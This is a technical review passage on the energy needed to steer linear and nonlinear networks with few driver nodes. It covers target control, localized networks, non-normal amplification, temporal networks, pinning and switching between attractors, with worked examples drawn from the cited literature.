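In a random network of 300 nodes, the balloon gave a closer upper estimate than the single path, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. Most energies were still well below the balloon's estimate. The balloon leaves out longer routes, which also carry part of the signal.

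When there are two targets, the one farther from the driver largely determines the worst-case energy. But distance doesn't explain the most extreme case, in which the targets lie equally far from a single driver on opposite sides of an infinite line. They always receive the same signal, so no amount of energy can drive their states apart.

### Prescribing the state of only some nodes

Many tasks involve more than one target but far fewer than all the nodes. A drug, for example, may need to change the levels of a few proteins without bringing every other molecule in the cell to a chosen level. Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino (2016), in *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks*, studied how the energy depends on the number of targets, q. The calculation uses only the rows and columns of W that belong to target nodes. If this smaller matrix is W_q and the targets have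 to reach the states y from rest, the energy is

E = y′W_q⁻¹y,

and the worst case is one divided by the smallest eigenvalue of W_q.

Dropping a target can never raise the worst-case energy. Klickstein and colleagues derive this from Cauchy's interlacing theorem, by which the eigenvalues of the smaller matrix lie between those of the larger one. It can also be shown directly. The smallest eigenvalue of W is the minimum of x′Wx over all unit vectors x. The smallest eigenvalue of W_q is the minimum over only those unit vectors with zeros at all the untargeted nodes, and a minimum over fewer candidates cannot be lower.

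In their three-node example, one manoeuvre takes an energy of 382 when all three final states are targeted and 66.3 when only one is. The energy falls to about a sixth, although their text says it is reduced "by a sixth".

The interlacing theorem doesn't determine how fast the energy falls. For that, Klickstein and colleagues simulated scale-free networks and chose targets at random, from 10% of the nodes up to all of them. The average logarithm of the worst-case energy rose almost in a straight line with the share of nodes targeted:

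average log E ≈ η · q/n,

where η depends on the network. If the relation were strictly proportional, a network that needed 10⁴⁰ with every node targeted would need 10²⁰ with half of them and 10⁴ with a tenth.

About half of all nodes received an input in these simulations, so there were never more than about two targets per driver. Reducing the share of drivers from a half to a fifth roughly doubled η, as did shortening the control time by four orders of magnitude. Making the distribution of links more uneven, by lowering γ from 3 to slightly above 2, raised η by a factor of ten to twenty. The simulations used 100 to 200 digits of precision, which avoids rounding errors but makes the results less relevant to practical controllers.

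The 2014 proof for stable symmetric networks in the stepwise model can be extended to m drivers and q targets. The proof uses a direction that the inputs of the last k steps cannot reach. If that direction may involve only the targets, one still exists whenever km is less than q. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the same bound holds with k = ⌈q/m⌉ − 1, which depends on the number of targets per driver instead of the number of nodes per driver. For a single driver and the same λ, the bound for 100 targets is the same whether the network has 100 nodes or a million. A controller with few inputs can therefore avoid this source of exponential growth by steering only a few nodes, provided they are not too far from the drivers.

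Duan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Energy cost for target control of complex networks*, found that the energy needed to control different target sets of the same size can differ by several orders of magnitude. In one of their examples, the driver, node 1, is linked to nodes 2, 3 and 4, and only node 2 also has a link to itself. If nodes 3 and 4 start from rest, no input can bring them to different states, so the network as a whole is uncontrollable. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 can still reach any combination of states. Bringing nodes 2 and 3 to the hardest combination at unit distance in three steps takes an energy of about 2.6.

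A larger random set of targets is also more likely to include one far from every driver. Klickstein and Sorrentino think such distant targets explain why energies vary so widely between sets of the same size. The straight line in the simulations may therefore reflect distance as well as the number of targets.

Reducing the number of targets lowered the energy more in real networks than in randomly rewired versions where every node kept its number of links. Klickstein and colleagues found that η fell in every case after such rewiring. Yan and colleagues had found that similar rewiring hardly affected the energies in symmetric networks with every node targeted. Which of two networks needed more energy could also depend on the number of targets. A logic circuit needed more than a metabolic network when all nodes were targeted, but less when fewer than about 60% were.

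### Distance when links differ in strength

Counting links works poorly when some are much stronger than others. Duan, Nishikawa and Motter (2022), in *Prevalence and scalable control of localized networks*, introduced an *information distance*, in which weak links are long and strong links short. They compare each link with the largest entry of A, including the diagonal, and give it the length z that solves

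v(z) = largest entry / strength of the link, with v(z) = (1 + z)^1.2 · e^(z^0.9).

The distance between two nodes is the total length of the shortest route between them. A link with a tenth of the maximum strength has a length of about 1.3, and one with a hundredth has a length of about 3.2, so two of the stronger links in a row are shorter than one of the weaker. Because the largest entry may be on the diagonal, fast decay at the nodes makes every link longer, which agrees with the effect of r on the endless line.

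Let d be the distance from the worst-placed node to its nearest driver. Duan and colleagues show that the signal reaching this node is at most proportional to 1/v(d), so its diagonal entry in W is at most proportional to 1/v(d)². The smallest eigenvalue of W can't exceed any diagonal entry, and they arrive at

worst-case energy ≥ v(d)²/(constant × m).

The bound grows almost exponentially with the distance d, and increasing d from 10 to 20 multiplies it by about 4.5 million. It applies to directed and weighted networks, and when there are several drivers, d is the distance to the nearest one. Keeping the energy low requires a driver near every node, so a large share of nodes must usually be drivers.

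The constant depends on the network and the control time, so the formula describes how the energy grows but doesn't give a usable value. It can also fail to predict very high energies. In the one-way chain without self-links, every link is as strong as the largest entry of A, so it has practically no length. The information distance from one end to the other is therefore close to zero even with 20 nodes, although moving only the last node takes an enormous amount of energy.

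Duan and colleagues call a network *localized* if each node interacts strongly only with a small neighbourhood, as measured by this distance. They tested 50 real networks, defining a node's neighbourhood as the nodes close enough to allow an interaction at least 5% as strong as that node's strongest one. The average neighbourhood contained less than 5% of the network in all 50 networks, and less than 1% in nearly 90% of them. In model networks, its size did not grow with the number of nodes. These results support the idea that most nodes in a large network are far from any given driver, but the test measured interaction strength, not control energy.

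### Many drivers with local information

Localized networks need many drivers, but each driver may need little information about the rest of the network. Duan and colleagues studied feedback controllers that minimize a combination of effort and deviation from the desired state. They show that in a localized network the best response to a disturbance is concentrated near where the disturbance began, so distant drivers contribute little. They therefore designed each driver's response from a small part of the network, using only measurements from nearby nodes.

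In a model of the power grid in the eastern United States, 80% of renewable generation suddenly disappeared and then returned in two stages. Without control, the grid became unstable. Controllers that divided the grid into neighbourhoods of ten generators kept it stable, as did a controller with information from the whole grid. Local control also worked nearly as well as global control in a model of an epidemic spreading by air travel, and it brought simulated brain activity in Alzheimer's disease close to a healthy pattern.

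In the main comparison of performance and computing time, every node was a driver. In a separate test with drivers at only half of the nodes, both local and global control brought coupled oscillators to a common frequency but could not align them completely, although both could when every node was a driver. When Duan and colleagues looked for the best places for a limited number of drivers, they still used 2,500 for the power grid's 3,907 generators and 600 for 638 brain regions.

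Returning a stable network to rest is also easier than steering it to an arbitrary state. A feedback controller can let most patterns decay by themselves, and it never has to produce the combination of states that is hardest to reach.

Haber, Molnar and Motter (2025), in *Global network control from local information*, returned to the problem of reaching a prescribed state at a prescribed time. The minimum-energy input contains W⁻¹, which usually has almost no zero entries even if most entries of W are zero. Computing each driver's input therefore requires, in principle, the starting and target states of the whole network. But most entries of W⁻¹ may be tiny. Haber and colleagues replace W⁻¹ with a matrix whose only nonzero entries are for pairs of nearby nodes, chosen to make its product with W as close as possible to the identity matrix.

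How well this works depends mainly on the condition number κ of W. For networks such as lattices, where the nonzero entries of W lie in a band around the diagonal, the entries of W⁻¹ shrink with distance from the diagonal at least as fast as powers of

(√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1).

The factor is raised to a power equal to twice the distance from the diagonal divided by the width of the band. When κ is 100, the factor is 0.82, and a few multiplications make distant entries small. When κ is 10¹², the limit that Chen and colleagues used, the factor is 0.999998. Halving the bound then takes about 350,000 multiplications, so the formula does not justify ignoring distant nodes in any network of ordinary size.

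In simulations on random networks of about 600 and 700 nodes, both the error and κ fell as Haber and colleagues added drivers. With a fixed neighbourhood size and inputs at every node, the error hardly changed as the networks grew. With inputs at every node, the method also steered a linear model of Iceland's power grid, which has 35 generators and 189 other nodes, back to synchrony after small disturbances. With few drivers, κ is usually very large, and a controller that relies on local information then either misses its target or needs state information from much more of the network.

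## Which networks escape the exponential cost, 2016 to 2023

The 2014 theorem gives little information about networks close to instability, where the effects of past inputs hardly fade, or networks far from normal, where a signal can grow before it dies away. Either property can lower the control energy for a given number of drivers, and in special cases the exponential growth disappears.

### Slow decay and undamped oscillation

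Gustav Lindmark and Claudio Altafini studied the first property in *Minimum energy control for complex networks* (final version 2018). The real part of an eigenvalue of A sets how fast a pattern decays or grows, and the imaginary part sets how fast it oscillates. Lindmark and Altafini generated random networks of 1,000 nodes whose eigenvalues fill an ellipse, and squeezed the ellipse towards the imaginary axis by correlating the two links between each pair of nodes. They placed the drivers at random. The worst-case and average energies were lowest when the real parts were closest to zero, whatever the number of drivers.

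Their measure covers both the departure from rest and the return to it. A pattern that decays fast takes a lot of energy to move away from rest, and one that grows fast takes a lot of energy to bring back. Slow patterns take little energy in both directions. Lindmark and Altafini connect this to an older theorem about inputs with a fixed size limit. With such inputs, a controller can take a controllable network from any state to any other in finite time only if every eigenvalue has a real part of zero.

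Masses joined by frictionless springs meet that condition. Their vibrations don't decay, so an early push has as much effect as a late one. In coordinates based on the natural vibrations, W is nearly diagonal for a long control time T, and its diagonal entries grow in proportion to T. Doubling the time therefore halves the energy needed in every direction, whereas in a stable network extra time eventually stops reducing it.

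Power grids behave roughly like such oscillators with a little damping. Lindmark and Altafini modelled four grids with between 236 and 4,941 nodes and varied the damping over four orders of magnitude. The control energy rose with the damping in all four grids.

These experiments compared networks of fixed size, and some used many drivers (400 for 1,000 nodes in one supplementary example). They don't establish how the energy grows with the number of nodes per driver. Slow decay helps only if the patterns also differ in something else, such as their frequency. In a symmetric network nothing oscillates, and the controller can separate patterns only by their decay rates.

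Slow decay also raises the trace of W. *The Frequency Response of Networks as Open Systems* (2025) estimates this trace as m/(2|a|) in strongly damped networks, where |a| is the decay rate of the slowest pattern. But a large trace doesn't guarantee a low worst-case energy.

Lindmark and Altafini also looked for good driver nodes. They drove the nodes with the highest ratio of total outgoing link weight to total incoming link weight. Compared with random drivers, this cut the worst-case energy by a factor of more than two in sparse random networks, and by up to two orders of magnitude in scale-free networks where a few nodes had very many outgoing links. In a network of 1,572 US airports, 582 drivers chosen this way had a lower computed energy than the 582 that structural controllability requires, even though the first set failed the structural test and its true energy was therefore infinite.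 Both Gramians were so close to singular that the computation could not distinguish infinite energy from extremely high energy.

### How a stable network amplifies a signal

A network is normal if AA′ = A′A. *From Model-Based to Data-Driven Control of Network Dynamics* (Baggio, 2020) illustrates the difference between normal and non-normal networks with two nodes that decay at rates 1 and 2. Without a link between them, the network is normal, and after a push it only moves closer to rest. Adding a one-way link of strength 10 from the first node to the second makes the network non-normal. The eigenvalues are still −1 and −2, but if the first node starts at 1, the second climbs from 0 to 2.5 before both fade.

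The eigenvalues describe the network's long-run behavior, but its initial behavior depends on the *numerical abscissa* ω, the largest eigenvalue of (A + A′)/2. The squared distance from rest changes at the rate x′(A + A′)x, so ω is the fastest rate at which any state can initially move away from rest. In a stable normal network, ω is negative because it equals minus the slowest decay rate. In the two-node example with the link, ω is about 3.5.

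Baggio, Pasqualetti and Zampieri (2023), in *Energy-Aware Controllability of Complex Networks*, give bounds that depend on the sign of ω. If ω is negative,

smallest eigenvalue of W ≤ constant × ν^(n/m), with ν = (‖A‖ + ω)/(‖A‖ − ω),

where ‖A‖ is the norm of A. Because ν is below 1, the energy grows at least exponentially with the number of nodes per driver. If ω is positive, only a much weaker bound remains:

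smallest eigenvalue of W ≤ −m/(2 tr A).

One can derive the first bound by turning the continuous network into a stepwise one and then applying the counting argument of 2014. With p = ‖A‖, the Gramian W also satisfies W = FWF′ + GG′, where F = (pI − A)⁻¹(pI + A) and G = √(2p)(pI − A)⁻¹B. W is therefore the Gramian of a stepwise network with m inputs, in which each step shrinks every state to at most √ν times its length.

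The second bound comes from an exact identity. Multiplying the Lyapunov equation by W⁻¹ and taking the trace gives

tr(B′W⁻¹B) = −2 tr A.

The left side is the sum, over all drivers, of the energy needed to move that driver alone by one unit. For the two colleagues in the first section, the right side is 8, which is why moving the first colleague alone took an energy of 8 however strong the link was. The worst-case energy is at least the average of the m drivers' energies, so if every node decays at rate δ, it is at least 2δn/m.

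This identity holds whatever the sign of ω, so in continuous time the energy grows at least in proportion to the number of nodes per driver, unless the average decay rate falls as the network grows. A positive ω allows growth this slow but doesn't guarantee it.

### A one-way line with decay and amplification

The gap between the two bounds is easiest to see in a line of nodes that all decay at rate δ, with one-way links of strength α and a driver at the start:

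dxᵢ/dt = −δxᵢ + αxᵢ₋₁.

For a long line, ω is close to α − δ, so it is positive when the links are stronger than the decay. According to Baggio and colleagues, the smallest eigenvalue of W falls like (α/(α + 2δ))²ⁿ for every α. The largest eigenvalue grows like (α/δ)²ⁿ, but only if α exceeds δ. With δ = 1, each added node eventually changes the energies by these factors:

| Link strength α | Hardest state | Easiest state |
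|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 25 | levels off |
| 1 | × 9 | levels off |
| 2 | × 4 | ÷ 4 |
| 4 | × 2.25 | ÷ 16 |
| 10 | × 1.44 | ÷ 100 |

Stronger links slow the exponential growth of the worst case but never stop it. Meanwhile the easiest state becomes exponentially cheaper.

W has an explicit inverse in this example, because it is a rescaled table of binomial coefficients. For a line of 20 nodes with α = 4 and δ = 1, moving one node by one unit and leaving all the others at rest takes these energies:

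| Node moved alone | Energy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 7 | about 650,000 |
| 20 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |

The last node in the line is by far the easiest to move, because a tiny input at node 1 grows enormously before it arrives. The same growth raises the energy needed to control the early nodes. Any signal that moves node 7 grows as it travels on, and the controller has to cancel it at all 13 nodes further along.

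The volume of the ellipsoid of reachable states is especially misleading here. For α = 4, the geometric mean of the n energies along its axes halves with each added node, while the worst case more than doubles. (The exact mean is 2δ(2δ/α)ⁿ⁻¹; a table in the talk by Baggio and colleagues prints an exponent about twice as large.)

A stronger form of structural controllability does not limit the energy either. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) reviews a test for networks that are controllable for *every* choice of nonzero link weights, not just almost every choice. The test starts with the drivers coloured black and all other nodes white. Whenever a black node has links to exactly one white node, that white node turns black. The network passes if every node turns black. The one-way line passes when node 1 is the driver, since each node links to at most one other, but its worst-case energy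 still grows exponentially for every α and δ.

### Difficult and easy networks

To compare networks as they grow, Baggio considers a sequence of stable networks, one for each n, with unlimited control time and a number of drivers that stays below a fixed limit. The sequence is *difficult to control* if there are positive constants k₁ and k₂ such that, for every n,

smallest eigenvalue of W ≤ k₁e^(−k₂n).

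A network is *easy to control* if no such constants exist. This definition is broad enough to include a network whose energy grows as the tenth power of n. In some earlier work, including Baggio's 2020 talk, "easy" applied only to networks whose energy stays below a fixed limit at every size.

Under Baggio's theorem, a growing network is difficult to control if two conditions hold. First, A is diagonalizable, and the condition number of its eigenvector matrix, cond(V), grows no faster than some power of n. Baggio calls such networks quasi-normal, and they include every normal network. Second, all eigenvalues of A stay within a fixed, bounded region strictly to the left of the imaginary axis.

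The second condition rules out two ways of escaping exponential growth. It keeps the eigenvalues from approaching the imaginary axis, as they do when friction vanishes from a network of oscillators, and from spreading to ever higher frequencies, as they do in Penzl's example of 101 oscillating states.

A network that fails one of the conditions can still be difficult to control. The one-way line is an example, failing the first condition because its matrix is not diagonalizable. Baggio and colleagues call a general description of non-normality in terms of network structure "quite elusive". They add that upper bounds on the energy are much harder to prove than lower bounds, because they also require a strategy for placing the drivers.

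### The control energy exponent

Among difficult networks, some are much worse than others. The control energy exponent measures how fast the worst-case energy grows:

ρ = lim sup −(1/n) ln(smallest eigenvalue of W), as n goes to infinity.

Each added node eventually multiplies the energy by about e^ρ. Baggio and Zampieri (2023), in *Controllability of Large-Scale Networks*, derived closed formulas for ρ in networks with one driver. Besides the theorem's two conditions, the formulas require robust controllability. This means that the smallest change to A and B that would make the network uncontrollable may shrink as n grows, but no faster than an inverse power of n. With this third condition, the energy grows exponentially and no faster.

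The derivation separates the decay rates from the position of the driver, as Yan and colleagues did in 2015. Baggio and Zampieri (2022), in *Worst-case control energy of single-input network systems*, had already rewritten W in terms of the matrix K from that calculation, which is a Cauchy matrix and has an explicit inverse. Under the three conditions, everything that depends on the driver changes the energy by at most a power of n and drops out of the exponent. If the eigenvalues settle into a density φ as n grows, the result is

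ρ = 2 max ∫ ln|(λ + μ)/(λ − μ)| φ(μ) dμ,

where the maximum runs over all λ at which φ is positive. The integrand is built from the same ratios as the product of Antoulas, Sorensen and Zhou, averaged over a continuous spread of eigenvalues.

Baggio's first example is a line with two-way links of strength 1 in which every node decays at rate 3. Its eigenvalues lie between −5 and −1 and crowd towards both ends. The average of ln|λ − μ| is 0 for every λ in this range. The average of ln|λ + μ| is largest at λ = −5, where it is ln(4 + √15), or about 2.06. Hence

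ρ = 2 ln(4 + √15) ≈ 4.13,

and each added node multiplies the worst-case energy by about 62. Klickstein and Sorrentino's formula for the same decay rate and link strength gave a factor of only 6.9 per link, but there a single target had to reach a prescribed state and all other nodes could end up anywhere.

The formula also shows that control energy still grows exponentially in a symmetric network close to instability. If the decay rate in this line falls from 3 towards 2, where the line becomes unstable, the growth factor per node drops only from 62 to 34.

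Baggio applied the formula to two kinds of random network in which every node links to every other. The weights come from a normal distribution, scaled so that the eigenvalues stay bounded as n grows. The decay rate is again 3.

| Network with one driver | Exponent ρ | Factor per added node | Do the conditions hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way line | 4.13 | 62 | yes |
| Random, symmetric | 5.29 | about 200 | yes, with a probability that tends to 1 |
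| Random, not symmetric | 4.61 | about 100 | two of the three unproved |

The eigenvalues of the last kind fill a disc evenly, by a known theorem. But the exponent of 4.61 depends on two assumptions, quasi-normality and robust controllability, and Baggio's slides have question marks beside both.

When the eigenvalues lie off the real axis, the formula quantifies the effect of friction. If n states all decay at a slow rate ε and oscillate at evenly spaced frequencies up to Ω, and the driver participates equally in every pattern, the exponent is about 2πε/Ω per state. For 1,000 states, a decay rate of 1% of Ω multiplies the worst-case energy by about 10²⁷, while a rate of 0.1% multiplies it by only about 500. The controller needs a time of about πn/Ω to distinguish n frequencies in this range, and its first inputs fade during that time. One driver can therefore handle proportionally more states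 when friction is lower.

In 2023, Baggio listed finding the exponent for several drivers as ongoing work. The eigenvalue formulas that Trélat and Zuazua published in 2026 still assume a single input. For symmetric networks, a lower bound on the energy growth is known. In the two-way line with decay rate 3, Beckermann and Townsend's theorem implies that the worst-case energy for n nodes and m drivers grows at least as fast as 27^(n/m). The exact rate with one driver is 62ⁿ.

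### Networks that stay cheap to control

In the stepwise model, some networks avoid any growth in energy. One example is Olshevsky's one-way chain with links of weight c ≥ 1. The diagonal entries of W are then 1, c², c⁴ and so on, so the hardest state to reach takes an energy of 1. Every eigenvalue of A is zero, which makes the chain as stable as a network can be. If c > 1, a signal grows as it moves along the chain, then leaves at the far end.

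Pasqualetti and Zampieri (2014), in *On the controllability of isotropic and anisotropic networks*, distinguished networks whose weights favour no direction from those that carry signals mainly one way. An example that Baggio takes from their joint work is a line with two-way links, where each node acts on the next with weight c, on the previous one with weight b and on itself with weight a. When the backward links are weak enough that a(b + c) > 4bc, the energy from one end stays bounded at any length if

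c + b − a ≥ 1.

The second inequality means that no wave-like pattern in the middle of a long line weakens from one step to the next. A line with a = 0.3, b = 0.05 and c = 1.3 satisfies both inequalities and is stable because no eigenvalue exceeds 0.81. No symmetric line can satisfy both.

*The Role of Diameter in the Controllability of Complex Networks* (Bianchin, Pasqualetti and Zampieri, 2015) extended the result to a ring with one driver. In the paper's example, the forward links have weight 1.12, and the backward links and self-links have weight 0.01. The worst-case energy stayed within about 0.04% of 1 for rings of up to 100 nodes.

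The ring is stable only if the link that closes it in the forward direction is extremely weak, because otherwise the signal comes back larger than it left. A closing weight of 1/2ⁿ keeps a ring of n nodes stable. At 100 nodes, a weight of 0.00001 would make it unstable, and the permitted weight shrinks further as the ring grows. One weak, unintended link from the end of the ring to its start can therefore destabilize a network that otherwise takes little energy to control.

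Bianchin and colleagues also proved that networks without loops can be cheap only if they are long. Their bound concerns the diameter, the number of links between the two nodes that are farthest apart. If both links between each pair of neighbours have the same sign, rescaling the nodes makes the matrix of such a network symmetric, and the 2014 theorem applies at the price of an extra factor:

smallest eigenvalue of W ≤ (A_max/A_min)^(2·diameter) × μ^(2(⌈n_μ/m⌉ − 1))/(1 − μ²).

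Here A_max and A_min are the sizes of the strongest and weakest links, and n_μ is again the number of eigenvalues with absolute value at most μ. The first factor limits how much amplification can build up along a path. The second shrinks exponentially if n_μ grows in proportion to n.

For example, a tree of about a million nodes, in which every node has two successors, has a diameter of only 38. If the strongest link is ten times as strong as the weakest, amplification contributes at most a factor of 10⁷⁶. With one driver and half of the eigenvalues no larger than 0.9, the second factor is around 10⁻⁴⁶⁰⁰⁰. So no choice of directions within that range of weights could make it possible to control the tree with little energy.

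A long diameter isn't enough to avoid exponential growth either, because the links also have to favour the same direction consistently. Bianchin and colleagues considered loop-free networks with random weights. Along any path in these networks, some links favour one direction and some the other, so the logarithm of the net amplification behaves like a random walk and grows only as the square root of the path's length. The loss from fading grows in proportion to n and eventually outweighs the amplification. This argument assumes that a fixed share of the eigenvalues stays small, an assumption Bianchin and colleagues supported with a simulation of 1,000 nodes.

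In other work, summarized in Baggio's 2020 talk, Baggio and Zampieri found that strong amplification in networks without negative links also requires both a long distance between the driver and the affected nodes and links that point mainly one way. Even so, Baggio said that characterizing the networks that need little control energy was still a largely open problem.

In continuous time, the average decay rate has to fall as the network grows if the energy is to stay bounded. Zhao and Pasqualetti (2016), in *Networks with Diagonal Controllability Gramians*, study networks in which W has no off-diagonal entries, and the simplest possibility is that W is a multiple w of the identity matrix. All directions then take the same energy. With one driver, the Lyapunov equation becomes

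w(A + A′) = −BB′.

So only the driver may decay, at a rate γ = 1/(2w), and every other link must come with a return link of equal strength and opposite sign. In a chain of this kind, each node pushes the next one up with strength s and is pushed back down with the same strength. A disturbance travels along the chain as a wave and drains out through the driver. Reaching any state at unit distance takes an energy of 2γ, regardless of the chain's length.

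The controller needs more time instead of more energy. The decay rates of all the patterns add up to γ, so the slowest pattern decays at a rate of at most γ/n, and W takes at least on the order of n/γ to approach its final value.

Any added friction also makes the chain's control energy grow exponentially with its length. If every node decays at an additional rate ε, however small, ω becomes −ε and the first bound of Baggio and colleagues applies again.

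## Steering with few inputs outside the fixed linear model, 2013 to 2026

The exponential results assume that links never change, that the target may be any state, and that nodes respond in proportion to what they receive. Researchers have dropped each of these assumptions in turn, and control often required much less energy. But the lower-energy methods mostly reach a narrower set of states.

### Links that switch on and off

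Many links exist only part of the time, such as conversations or data packets between moving radios. Li, Cornelius and colleagues (2016), in *The fundamental advantages of temporal networks*, modelled such a network as a sequence of fixed networks, called snapshots, with the same driver nodes throughout. For two snapshots that each last a time h, the Gramian is

W = W₂ + e^(A₂h) W₁ e^(A₂′h),

where W₁ and W₂ are the Gramians of the two snapshots on their own. The second term contains the effects of the earlier inputs, which the links of the second snapshot carry forward. The minimum energy is still x_f′W⁻¹x_f.

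Switching connections over time can make an uncontrollable network controllable. In the earlier newsletter example, an editor could not set two readers at odds if both forgot at rate 2, because they always received the same signal. If the first reader instead subscribes for one unit of time and the second for the next, the editor can send them different messages and steer the network to (0, 0.71, −0.71) with an energy of about 1,060.

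Li and colleagues compared changing networks with fixed ones that contained all the links at once. In records of face-to-face contacts among 113 people at a conference, with 20% of them as drivers, the changing network became controllable after 71 snapshots, while the fixed network needed the combined links of 185. In a model network of 20 nodes with two snapshots of a millionth of a time unit each, the average control energy was more than 130 orders of magnitude lower for the changing network than for the fixed one. In a 34-node network built from data exchanges between radios, with one driver, it was 274 orders of magnitude lower.

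Li and colleagues compare the mechanism to sailing. In a fixed network, a controller moving the state in a direction that requires a lot of energy must push against the network's dynamics the whole way. When the links change, it can wait for a snapshot in which that direction requires less energy, as a sailor waits for the wind to turn.

Much of the gap comes from the extremely short control times. With one driver and 20 nodes, the worst-case energy of a fixed network grows as T^(−39) as the control time T shrinks. At short times, an input's effect in any direction is close to a polynomial in the time remaining. A switch allows a different polynomial in each half of the period, so each power of time can serve two directions instead of one. With one switch, the growth can therefore slow to T^(−21), but no further. When T is a millionth of a time unit, that difference alone accounts for 108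 orders of magnitude. One switch helps almost as much as a second driver, which would slow the growth to T^(−19).

Li and colleagues also write that steering a changing network in its hardest direction often takes less energy than steering its fixed counterpart in its easiest one. This can only be true of the 10,000 random targets they sampled. When the time T is short, moving a driver node alone takes an energy of about 1/T in either network, so the hardest of all directions in the changing network cannot take less energy than the easiest in the fixed one. Even with switching, some tasks remain far from feasible. In the radio network, one node's path to its target was still about 10³⁵ long, compared with 10⁶⁴ without switching.

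A companion paper, *Control energy scaling in temporal networks* (Li, Cornelius and colleagues, 2017), derives how the energy depends on snapshot length for symmetric networks that are controllable in every snapshot. If the network starts from rest and the snapshots are long, the last snapshot largely determines the trend. If some direction grows in that snapshot, the energy needed to reach the easiest state falls exponentially with snapshot length. If every direction decays in that snapshot, this energy levels off, unless growth in earlier snapshots outweighs the decay. These laws don't show whether energy still grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

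In the stepwise model, worst-case control energy still grows exponentially for stable symmetric networks that change over time. The 2014 proof does not require A to be the same at every step, so its lower limit on that energy holds if no eigenvalue in any snapshot exceeds some fixed λ below 1 in absolute value.

However, switching can bring the energy close to this limit, which fixed networks usually exceed by a wide margin. One example is a network of 100 nodes in which only the first is a driver. At each step the driver swaps states with a different partner, the other nodes keep theirs, and all states shrink by a tenth. Each input ends up alone at its own node but shrinks at every step after it enters, so the worst-case energy after 100 steps is 0.9^(−198), or about 1.1 × 10⁹. A fixed symmetric network with the same λ needs at least 8 × 10³⁴, by Penzl's bound.

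To compute the lowest-energy input, the controller also has to know the later snapshots in advance, because they determine how early inputs affect the final state. Li and colleagues assume that the controller cannot influence the order or timing of the links, but their formula uses the complete sequence. A controller that cannot predict the links will need more energy than they calculate.

### Five genes or 80% of them

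Müller and Schuppert (2011) challenged the second assumption, that the target may be any state, within months of the 2011 driver-node counts. Those counts implied that controlling a gene-regulation network would require controlling about 80% of its nodes. *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks* noted that laboratories were already turning one type of mammalian cell into another by raising the activity of one to five genes out of about 30,000. Müller and Schuppert argued that genes act together, so that five to fifteen patterns of activity describe most observable cell types. They concluded that controlling a cell should mean controlling its biologically possible states.

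Liu, Slotine and Barabási agreed in their reply that reprogramming is a different task from full control. A cell type is best seen as an attractor, a state or repeating cycle to which the system returns by itself after a small disturbance. Reprogramming moves the cell from one attractor to another, which may take far fewer drivers. In their example, a star network, one gene regulates all the others. Full control requires inputs at all nodes but one, but an input at the hub is enough if the differences between the other genes don't matter.

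The energies differ as sharply as the driver counts. If the newsletter's two readers both forget at rate 2 and the hub may end up in any state, moving the readers together to (0.71, 0.71) takes an energy of 6, but moving them apart is impossible without switching.

The reply also gave incomplete maps as a reason. The predicted share of drivers falls exponentially with the number of links, so if the true network had ten times as many links as the known one, the share would drop from 80% to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. That is still more than 3,000 of 30,000 genes. Missing links cannot explain why five genes were enough, and the difference in goals is the better explanation. Neither side estimated how much energy reprogramming takes.

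### Bringing every node to one common state

Engineers often want every node in a network to match, for example in frequency or direction of travel. In pinning control, a controller steers a small share of the nodes towards a reference, and the rest follow through their links. In their review *Controlling complex networks with complex nodes*, D'Souza, di Bernardo and Liu (2023) call this a striking example of control through few nodes.

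In the simplest case, nodes have no dynamics of their own and each moves towards its neighbours, through links that are equally strong in both directions. Every pinned node also receives the input g(s − xᵢ), where s is the common target and g sets how strongly the controller reacts. Let eᵢ = xᵢ − s be the error at node i. The links only even out the errors, so they never increase the sum of their squares, and the inputs reduce it:

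rate of change of ½ Σ eᵢ² ≤ −g × (sum of eᵢ² over the pinned nodes).

The left side can fall by no more than half the squared starting distance in total. The control energy is the integral of g²eᵢ² over the pinned nodes, and hence

energy ≤ (g/2) × (starting distance)².

Neither the number of nodes nor the number of drivers appears in this bound. With g = 1 and a network at unit distance from agreement on s, one pinned node needs an energy of at most 0.5, even with a million other nodes. Agreement takes little energy because it is mostly the links that bring the nodes together, and the controller never has to cancel side effects, as it would to hold neighbours at different values.

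Using few drivers makes control slow. The slowest error decays at a rate of at most gm/n, so with one pinned node among 1,000 and g = 1, it takes at least 1,000 time units to shrink to about a third. Raising g has a limited effect, because the pinned node's links limit its influence on the rest of the network.

Pinning becomes harder if the nodes have unstable or chaotic dynamics that drive them apart. *Flatness-based control of nonlinear complex networks* (Sendiña-Nadal, Leyva and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions that guarantee success. They depend on the nodes' own dynamics and on the Laplacian, the matrix that expresses how strongly links pull nodes together, restricted to the unpinned nodes. If all links have strength 1, the smallest eigenvalue of this restricted matrix is at most the number of links between pinned and unpinned nodes divided by the number of unpinned nodes. For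 ten pinned nodes with 20 links each in a network of 10,000, this limit is about 0.02. If a condition requires the eigenvalue times the coupling strength to exceed some rate, the coupling strength must be at least about 50 times that rate.

This estimate favours hubs, which have more links to unpinned nodes. Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues, citing earlier spectral work, report that hubs are the better choice when the controller pins few nodes, while poorly connected nodes may be better when it pins many. However, *Revealing Chaotic Dependence and Degree-Structure Mechanisms in Optimal Pinning Control* (2025) reports that the best set of nodes changes erratically with the size of the set, and that adapting the paper's selection rule to nonlinear dynamics is still an open problem.

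### Pushing a system into another basin

A stable linear network has one resting state, but many real systems have several, called attractors. An attractor's basin is the set of states from which the system moves to that attractor by itself. To switch the system to another attractor, a controller only has to push it into that attractor's basin.

Take a person who can settle on either of two opposed views, −1 and 1, according to

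dx/dt = x − x³ + u.

With enough time, an energy just above 1 moves the person's view from −1 past the border at 0, and the view then moves to 1 without further input. A linear model fitted around −1 predicts that getting from −1 to 1 takes an energy of 16, because in that model the pull back towards −1 never weakens.

In a network, the first change can set off others. Put n such people in a one-way chain in which each also receives half of the previous person's view:

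dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ − xᵢ³ + 0.5xᵢ₋₁.

If everyone starts with the negative view and the first person switches, the second person's negative view becomes unstable and they switch too, and so on down the chain. Energy just above 1 applied to the first person is enough to switch a chain of any length. The linear model around the starting state predicts that the worst-case energy eventually grows about 225-fold with each person added. That prediction is still correct for small displacements in arbitrary directions, while the chain reaction leads only to the state in which everyone has switched.

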